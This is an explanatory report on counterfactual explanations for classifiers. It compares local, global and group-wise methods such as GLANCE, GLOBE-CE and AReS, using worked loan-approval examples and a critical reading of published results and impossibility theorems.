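# Local, global and group-wise counterfactual explanations compared

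## Counterfactual explanations and the three levels

A counterfactual explanation states changes to an input that would change a classifier's decision. The classifier is usually a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject". It may contain millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons, but a counterfactual explanation can tell the reader which facts about the case would have had to be different without interpreting them. One of the earliest proposals came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who asked in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* what firms should tell people about automated decisions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In their example, a person was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000.

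Suppose a bank rejects that applicant along with five thousand others. With a local explanation, the bank would tell this one applicant about the £45,000. With a global explanation, it would tell everyone it rejected the same thing, for instance that cutting card debt by a third would reverse the decision. With group-wise explanations, it would sort the rejected applicants by the reason for their rejection, then tell those with heavily used cards to pay them down and those with short credit histories to build up accounts in good standing.

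### How the search works

Wachter and colleagues turned "the smallest change that flips the decision" into an optimisation problem. The search looks for the altered profile x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real profile, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is a candidate alteration of it. The trained classifier f returns a score, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The loss is the squared difference between f(x′) and y′. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the altered profile is from the real one, and the weight λ sets how much missing the target score counts relative to that distance. When λ is small, leaving the profile unchanged minimizes the objective even though the applicant is still rejected, so the procedure solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′.

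Training a classifier is the same kind of search, except that it adjusts the classifier's weights and keeps the cases fixed, so Wachter and colleagues could reuse ordinary training software. They ran the search from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck on a poor answer. The different answers can also serve as alternative explanations. Later papers often write the problem more simply, as distance plus λ times any standard penalty for being in the wrong class.

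The choice of d strongly affects which counterfactual the search selects. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (roughly, how far a typical person is from the median) and adding up the results. If the deviation is £10,000 for income and one for the number of open loans, a £15,000 raise counts as 1.5 and closing two loans counts as 2, so the search selects the raise.

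They compared distances with and without the weighting on a small neural network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the changes that would give an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unweighted squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4. The weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

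### Validity, coverage, cost, size, plausibility, actionability

An explanation is valid if the altered profile gets the desired decision. For one person, validity is a yes or a no. When many people share an explanation, it becomes a matter of how many people the explanation works for and at what cost. *GLANCE*, by Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, gives the clearest definitions. An action is a fixed set of feature changes, such as "savings +3". Coverage, which the paper calls effectiveness, is the share of rejected people who get the favourable decision from at least one action on offer. Each person's cost is the lowest cost among the actions that work for them, and size is the number of actions.

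Take three rejected applicants who need £1,000, £2,000 and £6,000 more in savings. The bank has several options:

| What the bank issues | Coverage | Average cost (£1,000s) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Save £2,000 more" | 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 action |
| "Save £6,000 more" | 3 of 3 | 6 | 1 action |
| "Save £2,000 more, or £6,000 if that fails" | 3 of 3 | 3.3 | 2 actions |
| A separate figure for each person | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 actions |
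| "Save more", with the amount set per person | 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 direction |

The average cost in the first row is low only because it leaves out the person for whom the change fails. The standard definition excludes such people, so a cost figure means little without the coverage figure. The last row matches the fourth because this example has only one feature. With several features, some people would have to change more if they followed a shared direction than if they followed their own best one.

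Papers don't always use terms such as "coverage" consistently. *Unifying Perspectives* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the percentage of people with valid counterfactuals, yet reports coverage of 1.00 and validity of 0.95 for the same method on the same credit data. Those figures are consistent only if the reported coverage counts everyone who received a counterfactual, even an invalid one.

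Cost is also a rough measure. It is usually the distance between old and new feature values. Wielopolski and colleagues also use a version that divides each feature into ten equal-sized bins and counts the boundaries a change crosses. Neither version measures how hard a change is for the person making it.

A counterfactual is plausible if the altered profile resembles people who exist in the data. A common test fits a statistical model to the people in the desired class and requires x′ to fall where the model estimates that enough of them lie. The student with the 8.4 average would fail this test. A counterfactual is actionable if the person could carry out the change. Methods typically handle this with constraints, such as allowing age to rise but never fall and keeping race and past records fixed. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods,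 scores validity, distance, the share of features changed and plausibility. It handles actionability through limits that the user attaches to the dataset beforehand, so a method's actionability depends on how well those limits reflect what people can change.

### Causal counterfactuals, recourse and importance scores

The loan statement describes only the classifier, though it sounds like a prediction about the applicant's life. Wachter and colleagues define their explanations with all other variables held constant, whereas a causal counterfactual would let those variables respond to the change. If the applicant reaches £45,000 by changing jobs, her time with her employer drops to zero, and the bank may reject her again for that.

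Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out on two grounds. One use of an explanation is to check a file for mistakes, and a wrong entry in one field needn't disturb the others. Accurate causal models are also very hard to build and to explain to lay people. The first reason is a good one for an applicant hunting for errors, but it doesn't help one who is about to change jobs. (Fairness research has yet another use of the word: it imagines the same person with a different race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same.)

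Recourse is a person's ability to obtain the favourable decision by changing things within their power. Many papers treat it as the same thing as a counterfactual, and *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) does so explicitly in a footnote. The law-school experiment shows that the two can differ. For two Black students, the search found that they would get an average prediction if they had a higher exam score and were white. Those counterfactuals are valid and reveal something important about the classifier, but they are worthless as recourse because the students cannot change their race.

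A feature-importance score measures how much a feature counted in a decision. It doesn't show how much more income an applicant would need for approval, even if income mattered most. Such scores often come from a simple model fitted around one case, and Wachter and colleagues found that these models can give widely varying estimates of importance even with a single variable. A counterfactual does give the amount of change needed, but only for the features on one route to approval, and a feature it leaves out may still matter. In the law-school experiment, race appeared in the Black students' counterfactuals but in none of the white students', though the same classifier scored them all.

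### What "global" means

The three levels differ in which people share the same shift from x to the counterfactual x′. In a local explanation, each person i gets a separate shift, x′ = x + dᵢ. In a global explanation, as Wielopolski and colleagues define it, everyone gets the same shift, x′ = x + d. In a group-wise explanation, each group g gets its own shift, x′ = x + d_g.

Other authors use "global" differently. Ley and colleagues use it for a scaled direction, x′ = x + kᵢd, where everyone shares the direction d but each person has their own multiplier kᵢ. They scale the direction because of the trade-off in the savings table, where a single fixed action either is too small for the people far from approval or makes everyone change as much as the farthest person needs to. Kavouras and colleagues define a global explanation as a small set of actions, at most four in their experiments. AReS,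 an earlier method that both papers discuss, produces a list of rules that identify subgroups by their features and give each a change to make.

Kavouras and colleagues object that a direction has no end point, so an applicant can't tell how far to go. They also found that on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, GLOBE-CE's default output came to 67 separate actions when written out, and its coverage fell sharply when they limited it to three. The objection is strong for an applicant who sees only the direction, but weaker for a developer who wants a summary of the whole population. GLOBE-CE also computes each person's multiplier, which a bank could use to tell applicants how far to go.

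The labels are also inconsistent across papers. Kavouras et al. present GLANCE as a global method, while Wielopolski et al. and Furman et al. classify it as group-wise and run it with a single group when they need a global method for comparison. A result for "global" explanations in one paper can therefore be a result for group-wise ones in another. It is safer to classify explanations by whom they are written for (one person, the whole rejected population, or each of several groups within it) and to state their form separately. Even then, a list of four actions could count as global or group-wise, because an auditor reads all four as one account of the population, while an applicant who uses only the one that works is in effect a member of a group.

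### Explanation groups and protected groups

"Group" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An explanation group is a set of people, usually formed by an algorithm, who receive the same explanation. A protected group is a set of people who share a legally or morally sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and it exists before any algorithm runs.

Wielopolski and colleagues give an example of the first kind. Using applications for home-equity credit lines, they allowed changes to five financial indicators, and their method sorted the rejected applicants into six groups. The largest group mainly needed to use less of its available revolving credit. Another seemed to be people with thin credit files who needed more accounts in good standing. The method doesn't check the share of women and men in each group, so any of the six could be mostly one or the other. Furman and colleagues write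 that group-wise methods let users inspect "specific clusters or demographic groups", which conflates two tasks that need different inputs.

### Who reads the explanation

Wachter and colleagues wrote for the affected person, who may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. Ley and colleagues wrote for developers, who want a fast summary of how a model behaves, possibly after every round of training, and they tested their method on machine-learning practitioners. An auditor or regulator wants to know whether the classifier treats protected groups differently. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics would probably serve that purpose better than explanations of individual decisions. The firm that runs the classifier has to produce all these explanations, but it has reasons to withhold details, which can expose trade secrets or help people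 game the system.

### A published table of ratings

*Unifying Perspectives* mainly presents a single method for computing all three kinds of explanation. In an appendix, Wielopolski and colleagues rate each level on six points. They don't define the points, so the questions in the second column are this report's interpretation.

| Point | Roughly, the question | Local | Global | Group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
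| Specificity | Does it fit the individual case? | High | Low | Moderate |
| Scalability | Can a firm produce it for many people? | Low | High | Moderate to high |
| Fairness analysis | Does it help expose unequal treatment? | Limited | Weak | Strong |
| Actionability | Can people act on it? | High, for each person | Low | High, for each group |
| Interpretability | Can readers take it in? | Complex | Abstract | Balanced |
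| Privacy concern | Could it expose someone's data? | Higher | Minimal | Minimal |

Group-wise explanations rate well in almost every row of the table. But the table summarizes earlier literature, and although Wielopolski and colleagues say it builds on seven previous works, they don't link any rating to a particular one. The ratings are also hard to compare. It is hard to say whether "limited" is better or worse than "weak", and "complex", "abstract" and "balanced" aren't points on one scale. The fairness row is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where a global explanation can reveal that a loan model disproportionately denies a specific demographic.

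The paper's experiments are relevant to some of the rows. They measure validity, coverage, distance, plausibility, cost, running time and the number of groups on six datasets. Running time is evidence about scalability, and the number of groups is limited evidence about interpretability, though no human readers took part.

The paper includes no experiment that tests the privacy row of its table, such as an attempt to recover a person's data from any kind of explanation. Its only support for rating local explanations as riskier is the word "individuals" in brackets.

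The fairness row is also untested, and the data would not have allowed a test. Two of the six datasets are artificial points on a plane, one contains chemical measurements of wine, and one contains images of handwritten digits. The credit data summarise applicants' credit reports. The sixth dataset consists of law-school records. Wachter and colleagues had found that race changed the predictions in this kind of data, but Wielopolski and colleagues kept only exam scores and grades.

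## Specificity: what a person loses when an explanation is shared

An applicant can't tell from a rating of "high", "moderate" or "low" specificity how much extra work a shared explanation will require, but a small example can quantify it.

### Four rejected applicants

A lender approves anyone who has at least 6 points of income or at least 6 points of savings. It has rejected four people, listed here with their income and savings: A (5, 1), B (4, 1), C (1, 5) and D (1, 3). The table shows how many points each person has to gain under different explanations, counting income and savings points equally.

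| What the lender issues | A | B | C | D | Mean cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate action for each person | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 4 actions |
| "Income +5" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 action |
| "Raise income", amount set per person | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 | 1 direction |
| "Income +2" or "savings +3" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 actions |
| "Raise income" or "raise savings", amount set per person | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 2 directions |
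| "Income +2", accepting 50% coverage | 2 | 2 | fails | fails | 2 | 1 action |

Local explanations give each person the smallest change that works for them, so no other scheme that works for all four can have a mean below 1.75. A single fixed action has to be big enough for the hardest case. If it changes only income, it must add 5, because C and D start at 1. "Savings +5" also works for everyone, as does "income +2 and savings +3", which gets A and B approved on income and C and D on savings. All three actions total 5 points, and no smaller total works for everyone. A was one point short of approval, so each requires A to change five times as much as necessary.

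"Income +5" moves A and B in the right direction but too far, and it moves C and D in the wrong direction. Scaling the direction to each person corrects the distance, so A needs only one point and B two, but C and D still need 5. The mean cost is then 3.25, the lowest that any single direction can achieve here, including mixtures of income and savings. Offering two fixed actions instead corrects the direction, but A has to change by 1 more than she needs to and C by 2 more. Two scaled directions correct both problems and return everyone to their local cost.

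That last result makes sharing look slightly better than it is. This lender's rule leaves only two sensible routes, so two directions are enough to include everyone's best one. The lender also still has to work out four separate amounts, which the count of two directions leaves out because people don't share them.

### Coverage, cost and size

The lender could also choose not to help everyone. With one fixed action, the minimum cost is 1 to help one applicant, 2 to help two, 3 to help three and 5 to help all four. D is left out until coverage is complete, and including D raises the cost for everyone from 3 to 5. At 50% coverage, two actions tie at a cost of 2: "income +2" helps A and B, while "income +1 and savings +1" helps A and C. The coverage figure doesn't show whether the lender left out B or C.

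Allowing more actions reduces the cost while still covering everyone. At full coverage, the lowest mean cost is 5 with one action, 2.5 with two, 2 with three and 1.75 with four, so each added action reduces it by less than the one before. Once the lender fixes any two of coverage, cost and number of actions, the data determine the best possible value of the third.

Artelt and Gregoriades (2024), in *A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations*, look for one change that works for everyone in a given group, or for as many of them as possible. They describe an earlier approach that first computes individual counterfactuals and then picks the one that works for the most people. This approach can miss a good shared action that is not among the individual counterfactuals. With this lender, it could never exceed 50% coverage, because none of the four individual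 actions works for more than two applicants.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) describes another approach, called CET, which minimizes a single score: cost plus a weight γ times the failure rate. The paper's own method treats the two as separate objectives. The difference matters even with four applicants and a single action. If the score counts the action's cost for everyone, whether or not it works for them, then recommending nothing is best when γ is below 4. Between 4 and 8, the best choice is the action that covers three people, and above 8 it is the one that covers all four. The 50% option is never the only best choice for any γ, so a lender who only adjusted γ might not notice it.

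Real data show a similar trade-off, though less cleanly. Kavouras and colleagues ran four versions of GLANCE that generated candidate actions differently and could keep at most eight. On HELOC, a dataset of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit lines, the average cost was 8.0 at 80% coverage, 18.4 at 95%, 20.4 at 96.1% and 24.9 at 96.4%. Some of the increase occurs because hard cases count toward the average only when the method covers them. Poor candidate actions can also raise the cost. On a German credit dataset, two versions reached 100% coverage, one at a cost of 2.35 and the other at 7.8.

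How much people lose by sharing an explanation also depends on the population. They lose little if most of them have similar routes to approval. *FACEGroup* (2024) compares group counterfactuals with those from FACE, a method that finds a feasible path for each individual. The group versions required only slightly more change on two versions of the Adult income data and on a student dataset. The gap was wider on COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, which the paper attributes to a shortage of feasible paths that require little change.

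### One formula for all three levels

It is hard to compare levels when each comes from a different algorithm. *Unifying Perspectives*, the paper with the table of ratings, gets around this with a single formula that can produce all of them:

new inputs = old inputs + magnitudes × group assignment × shared directions

or, in matrix form, X′ = X + K S V. (The paper uses a different letter for V.) Each row of V is a direction of change. Each row of S belongs to one person and contains a single 1, which marks the direction that person follows, and zeros elsewhere. K holds each person's multiplier, an idea taken from GLOBE-CE.

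For the lender's two scaled directions, V contains "income" (1, 0) and "savings" (0, 1). S assigns A and B to income and C and D to savings, and K contains the multipliers 1, 2, 1 and 3. Applicant D therefore moves from (1, 3) to (1, 3) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 6), which is enough for approval. Changing the settings changes the level:

| Explanation | Directions in V | Assignment S | Multipliers K | Lender's mean cost |
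|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One per person | Each person to their own | All 1 | 1.75 |
| Global, fixed action | One | Everyone to the same one | All 1 | 5 |
| Global, scaled direction | One | Everyone to the same one | Set per person | 3.25 |
| Group-wise | More than one, but fewer than the people | Learned | Set per person | 1.75 |

The paper uses the scaled version for its global method. With multipliers of 1, the group-wise version would produce fixed actions, like the pair that costs 2.5 in the example.

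### What the search rewards

Many group-wise methods either cluster people and then look for changes, or look for individual changes and then cluster those. The method in *Unifying Perspectives* learns the directions, multipliers and assignments together. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every number a little in whichever direction lowers a total penalty. With their standard weights, that total is

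distance + 10⁵ × validity + 10⁴ × plausibility + 10⁴ × split membership + 10⁴ × number of groups + 10 × similarity of directions

where each term after the distance is a penalty for doing badly on that point. The validity penalty stops once the desired class leads its nearest rival by a set margin, so the search has no reason to keep pushing toward complete certainty.

Group membership is hard to handle with gradient descent because a person is either in a group or not, which leaves nothing to adjust gradually. The method instead gives each person a score for every group and converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, always gives every group some share, whereas sparsemax picks the valid set of proportions closest to the scores, which can include exact zeros. If someone scores 1.5 for the income group and 0.3 for the savings group, softmax assigns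 them 77% to income and 23% to savings, while sparsemax assigns them entirely to income. But with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, sparsemax splits them 80 to 20. They would then follow a blend of the two directions and no longer share an explanation with a group.

An entropy penalty discourages these splits. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one proportion is 1 and the rest are 0, and highest when all the proportions are equal. The penalty on each person's memberships pushes that person into a single group. A second entropy penalty, on the shares of the population in each group, pushes people into fewer groups. As a side effect, it also favours one large group with a few small ones, because with two available groups an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. The similarity penalty, which has a much smaller weight, discourages groups whose directions are nearly the same.

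The plausibility term relies on a normalizing flow, a model that learns a reversible transformation between the data and a simple known distribution. Reversibility lets the model calculate how densely real cases of the desired class cluster around any altered profile. The term penalizes a profile only when this density falls below a threshold, and the penalty equals the shortfall. The threshold is the first quartile of the densities in the training data, so about a quarter of the real cases fall below it.

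The method has to be able to calculate gradients through the classifier, and it doesn't support categorical variables such as occupation.

### One method at three levels

The table gives the results with a neural network. The first number in each cell is the L2 (straight-line) distance between the old and new profiles, where lower is closer. The second is a plausibility score from an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and gives low scores to points that quickly become separated from the rest, so higher is more plausible.

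| Dataset | Global | Group-wise | Local | Groups found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs (artificial) | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.45 / −0.01 | 0.46 / 0.02 | 0.30 / 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Law school | 0.38 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.04 | 0.32 / 0.05 | 4.4 |
| Wine | 0.73 / 0.06 | 0.81 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.10 / 0.10 | 16.40 / 0.10 | 11.40 / 0.11 | 2.8 |
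| HELOC | 0.36 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.08 | 16.8 |

All the counterfactuals were valid except 9% of the global ones on Moons. Local counterfactuals were the closest on five of the six datasets, and on Moons and the digits they were about a third closer than the global ones. This is roughly what one would expect from the lender example. Group-wise distances fell between the local and global ones on only three datasets.

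Small differences in this table don't mean much. On Wine, the group-wise search found only one group, so it was effectively a global explanation, yet its distance was 0.81 and the global run's was 0.73. If two runs with the same structure can differ by 0.08, the gap between 0.38 and 0.36 on the law-school data may have nothing to do with the level. The paper's significance tests compare rival methods within each level, not the levels themselves. The group-wise figures need extra caution because the appendix prints identical ones for the neural network and for logistic regression, a simpler classifier. One set was probably copied from the other.

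On HELOC, unusually, the global explanation seems to require smaller changes from people than the local one. Specificity can't be the reason, because the local search could have given each applicant exactly the shift they received in the global run.

Plausibility explains much of the difference. All of the local counterfactuals on HELOC met the density threshold, compared with 46% of the global ones. Individual directions can take each person into a region full of approved applicants, but a single shared direction can't do this for everyone. The search uses these individual directions even when the distance is large, because it weights a shortfall in density ten thousand times as heavily as distance. The plain local method of Wachter and colleagues, which has no plausibility term, needed a distance of only 0.16, but 24% of its counterfactuals met the threshold.

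The group-wise result is harder to explain. Its distance was 0.48 and only 7% of its counterfactuals met the threshold, both worse than in the global run, even though the global solution was also available to it. *Unifying Perspectives* also reports an experiment that switches off parts of the penalty, and its result with the full settings matches the HELOC one. Without any of the group penalties, the distance was 0.50 and 9% met the threshold, so those penalties can't be the main problem. With only distance and validity kept, the distance rose to 1.01, about six times that of Wachter's method. With so little weight on distance, the search can overshoot the decision boundary with little to pull it back. It may also get stuck more easily when it has to learn directions, multipliers and memberships together. Either way, the group-wise figures reflect this search more than the shortest change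 a group could share.

The other measure of cost, which counts how many bin boundaries a change crosses, doesn't help compare the global and local HELOC runs. The paper prints exactly the same value for both, 10.75 with a standard deviation of 4.96, although their distances differ.

### From two groups to ten

A separate experiment in *Unifying Perspectives* isolates the effect of group size. It uses logistic regression on HELOC and fixes the number of groups at each value from 2 to 10, leaving the other settings unchanged.

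| Groups | Share meeting the density threshold | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Adding groups hardly changed the distance, and validity stayed at 0.98 or 0.99, but the resulting profiles were more like those of real approved applicants. In the lender example, a second direction reduced the change people had to make because the wrong direction required a large one. Here, two directions are enough to get nearly everyone approved, at about the same distance as with more directions.

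In the plausibility figures, each additional group after the fourth, up to the tenth, raises the share by 0.01 or 0.02, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the benefits level off after about seven groups. It is also strange that ten fixed groups reached 65% here when the automatic search reached 7% with about 17 groups. The classifiers may have been different, but a gap that large suggests that the quality of the search can matter more than the number of groups allowed.

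The digit images also suggest that explanations must be more specific to be realistic. To turn 9s into 0s, the method used two groups when it ignored plausibility and three when it included it. People write 9s in different ways, so a change that turns one 9 into a convincing 0 may leave a smudge on another.

The six groups of home-equity applicants described earlier give a better idea of what people would lose if they all received the same advice. Of the five features the search could change, the number of accounts in good standing could only rise. The share of revolving credit in use, the share of instalment loans still owed, and the number of revolving accounts with a balance could only fall. The number of instalment loans with a balance could go either way.

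Almost all the groups needed more accounts in good standing, and all of them benefited from using less revolving credit. A global explanation could convey both points. The groups differed mainly over instalment debt. The largest group could more or less ignore it, while another had to reduce both kinds of debt substantially. The smallest group had to do that and also add many accounts in good standing. If everyone had received the smallest group's advice, most people would have paid down loans that weren't holding them back, while the largest group's advice would have been too little for the people with the most debt. Even the six-group version reports only average changes, so it doesn't show how much any one member has to change.

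### Properties that cannot hold together

All of these losses depend on a particular dataset and algorithm. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what no method could achieve, however good its search. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and a person and returns a set of explanations. Each explanation is a list of feature values, such as "income = 6". They then define nine properties that an explainer might have:

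| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Everyone gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | People with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values the person already has |
| Coreness | It lists only values that everyone with that decision has |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the listed values, to anything else, changes the decision |
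| Novelty | It lists only values the person doesn't have |
| Strong validity | Nobody with the listed values gets the original decision |
| Weak validity | Giving this person the listed values changes the decision |

Feasibility suits explanations of the form "if your income had not been 5", which refer to something the person has now, while novelty suits the more familiar form, "if your income had been 6". The name "feasibility" is confusing because it has nothing to do with whether a person could make the change.

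Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations are impossible. Success is part of every one:

| Success cannot hold together with | Because |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality and Coreness | People with the same decision may have no value in common |
| Feasibility and Sceptical validity | For some people, every set of current values has a replacement that leaves the decision unchanged |
| Feasibility and Weak validity | Giving people values they already have changes nothing |
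| Non-triviality, Feasibility and Novelty | A person can't both have a value and lack it |
| Novelty and Strong validity | The values that guarantee a different decision may include one the person already has |
| Non-triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility | Two people with the same decision may have no value in common to list |
| Non-triviality, Equivalence and Novelty | Two people with the same decision may between them already have every possible value |

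An explainer that is allowed to return nothing can satisfy the other eight properties by never returning anything. In practice, designers must therefore choose between leaving some people without an explanation and giving up another property.

The last combination matters most for shared explanations, and the Amgoud and Cooper proof of it is easy to restate as a lending example. Suppose a second lender checks only whether applicants have a credit card or a loan, and approves those who have exactly one of the two. It rejects Eve, who has neither, and Frank, who has both. Eve could qualify by getting a card, and Frank by paying off his loan. But no shared explanation can consist entirely of things that are new to both of them, because each possible value is already true of one of them. Having a card, for example, is new to Eve but already true of Frank. The lender could correctly tell both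 of them "have a card and no loan", but half of that is already true of each.

These limits apply to what an explainer can guarantee for every possible classifier, so a particular case can still have a good shared explanation. With the first lender, for example, no rejected applicant has "income = 6", and that value always leads to approval.

### What separates local from global explainers

Equivalence is the property that comes closest to separating global from local explanations. Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of explanation from their properties, two global and three local. Explainers that return every explanation of a given type satisfy Equivalence for both global types and violate it for all three local types. Global explanations must also hold across all possible profiles. "Income = 6" qualifies with the first lender because nobody with that income is rejected. The usual local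 counterfactual only has to work for the person who receives it. "Have a card" works for Eve, even though Frank has one and was rejected. Amgoud and Cooper show that almost all existing methods, including those that search for the nearest altered profile, produce this least demanding type. It is also the only local type that always exists.

The target "income = 6" is global in a different sense from a shared shift, because it fixes where people end up and lets the size of the change vary. The four original applicants would need changes of 1, 2, 5 and 5, the same as with the scaled income direction. If the lender told everyone "income = 6 or savings = 6", all four would have the same explanations and each could choose the smaller change, for a mean of 1.75. If it sent each person only the option with the smaller change, the explanations would no longer be the same for everyone and Equivalence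 would fail. The changes people need under a global explanation can therefore be as small as under a local one, provided that the list is short enough to read and people can work out which item suits them.

Amgoud and Cooper argue that explanations based on current values, when they exist, fit human preferences better because they are shorter and don't have to list every alternative. Whether they exist can depend on how a lender records its data, even if its rule and applicants stay the same. If the first lender records income in points, no rejected applicant has an explanation of this kind, since changing an income of 5 to 4 doesn't help. If it records only "below 6" or "at least 6", every rejected applicant shares the explanation "income below 6", because losing that value guarantees approval.

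Local and global explanations also differ in how hard they are to check. For a classifier written as a logical formula with yes-or-no features, checking that an ordinary local counterfactual works takes time proportional to the number of features. Checking a global explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, because the check must rule out exceptions among all possible profiles. But Amgoud and Cooper find that it is just as hard to check that a local counterfactual is the *nearest* one, which requires ruling out everything closer.

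The framework has no property for groups. A natural one would require identical explanations only within a group. That would resolve the conflict between Eve and Frank, because one group would be told to get a card and the other to pay off a loan. The lender would then have to decide who belongs in which group, and anyone it put in the wrong group would get advice that doesn't work.

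## How global explanations are computed

A bank that looks for shared actions only among each person's best changes can miss better shared actions, as in the example of the four rejected applicants. Kavouras and colleagues show why in their GLANCE paper (AAAI 2026) with a drawing of two rejected people and five possible actions.

The drawing has no numbers, but a small example works the same way. Suppose a lender requires both 2 × income + savings and income + 2 × savings to be at least 10. It has rejected Priya, who has 1 point of income and 5 of savings, and Quentin, who has 5 of income and 1 of savings. Cost is the straight-line distance between an applicant's old and new profiles.

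| Action | Works for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Income +1.2, savings +0.6 (Priya's best) | Priya | 1.34 |
| Income +0.6, savings +1.2 (Quentin's best) | Quentin | 1.34 |
| Income +1, savings +1 | Both | 1.41 |

If the lender can issue only one action for two people and chooses between each person's best action, it helps only one of them. An action that costs 5% more would help both, but the lender never considers it because it is neither person's best action.

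The problem arises because the lender's boundary has a corner, and Priya and Quentin face different sides of it. If the boundary were straight, the smallest change needed to cross it would be in the same direction for everyone, and the best action for the person farthest from it would work for everybody.

### Choosing the best few actions

Kavouras and colleagues define the general task as choosing a set of actions C to

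maximize coverage(C) and minimize mean cost(C), with at most s actions in C

As before, the mean leaves out anyone whom no action helps. Because there are two objectives, there is usually no single best set.

Choosing the best s actions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof relies on maximum coverage, a problem already known to be NP-hard. In maximum coverage, we are given a collection of sets and must choose s of them that together contain as many elements as possible. In the proof, each element becomes a rejected person, each set becomes an action that works for exactly the people in it, and costs are ignored. The best s actions then correspond to the best s sets, so any fast method for choosing actions would also solve maximum coverage quickly.

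A simple shortcut is to choose the action that helps the most people, then the one that helps the most of those who remain. Suppose action A works for people 1, 2, 3 and 4, action B for 1, 2 and 5, and action C for 3, 4 and 6. If two actions are allowed, the shortcut leads to A plus either B or C, which helps five people, while B and C together would help all six. The shortcut always helps at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

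Cost further complicates the choice of actions, because adding one never lowers coverage but can raise or lower the mean cost. The mean falls if someone already covered gets a lower-cost option, and it can rise if the new action covers someone new at a high cost.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for a bank that wants only four actions. A hundred candidates make about 3.9 million sets of four, and a computer can check them all, although a thousand candidates make 41 billion. Finding good candidates is harder, because the possible actions are endless and the best shared action may not be the best one for any individual. AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE differ mainly in where they get their candidates.

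### AReS: rules from common conditions

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, designed AReS for people who must vet a classifier before it is deployed. It outputs a list of rules, each with two "if" parts and a "then" part. For example, a rule might be that if an applicant is a foreign worker, and if they have lived at their current home for less than a year, then they should increase that time to one to two years. The first "if" picks out a subgroup, and the second describes the person's current situation. The "then" part must use the same features as the second "if" and change the value of at least one.

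To find such rules, AReS first divides numeric features into bins, so that a range such as "age 20 to 30" can serve as a condition. An algorithm called apriori then finds every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the people. It starts with single conditions and builds longer combinations only from parts that meet this threshold, since a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. AReS assembles these combinations into rules. A thousand combinations can produce as many as a billion possible rules, although many are excluded because their features don't match.

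AReS then selects a subset of the rules by maximizing a weighted sum of four scores. The scores are higher when the rules cover many people, give few people advice that fails, change features that are easy to change, and change them by small amounts. The search starts from the best single rule and keeps adding, deleting or swapping rules as long as the sum increases. In the experiments, the subset could have at most 20 rules and 10 subgroups, with at most seven conditions in the "if" parts of any rule.

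This kind of search is guaranteed to reach at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the best possible total, where k is the number of limits and δ is a small positive number. With three limits, that is just under 19%. Rawal and Lakkaraju use this guarantee to derive an upper bound on the share of people who get advice that doesn't work, but with three limits the bound is about 81%. Ley and colleagues, who developed GLOBE-CE, point out another weakness. The guarantee applies only to the selection from the candidate rules, so if all the candidates together work for 25% of people, no selection can work for more.

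In the experiments, AReS did much better than its guarantee, although the results varied with the classifier. On the German credit data, its advice worked for 99.6% of rejected applicants with logistic regression, 78% with a neural network and 40% with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules.

The cost scores are less informative. AReS can use experts' pairwise comparisons of features to learn how hard each one is to change. If 73% of the experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, income's cost is one unit higher. But Rawal and Lakkaraju used random probabilities in place of experts' answers, so the low costs they report aren't based on anyone's judgement of how hard the features are to change.

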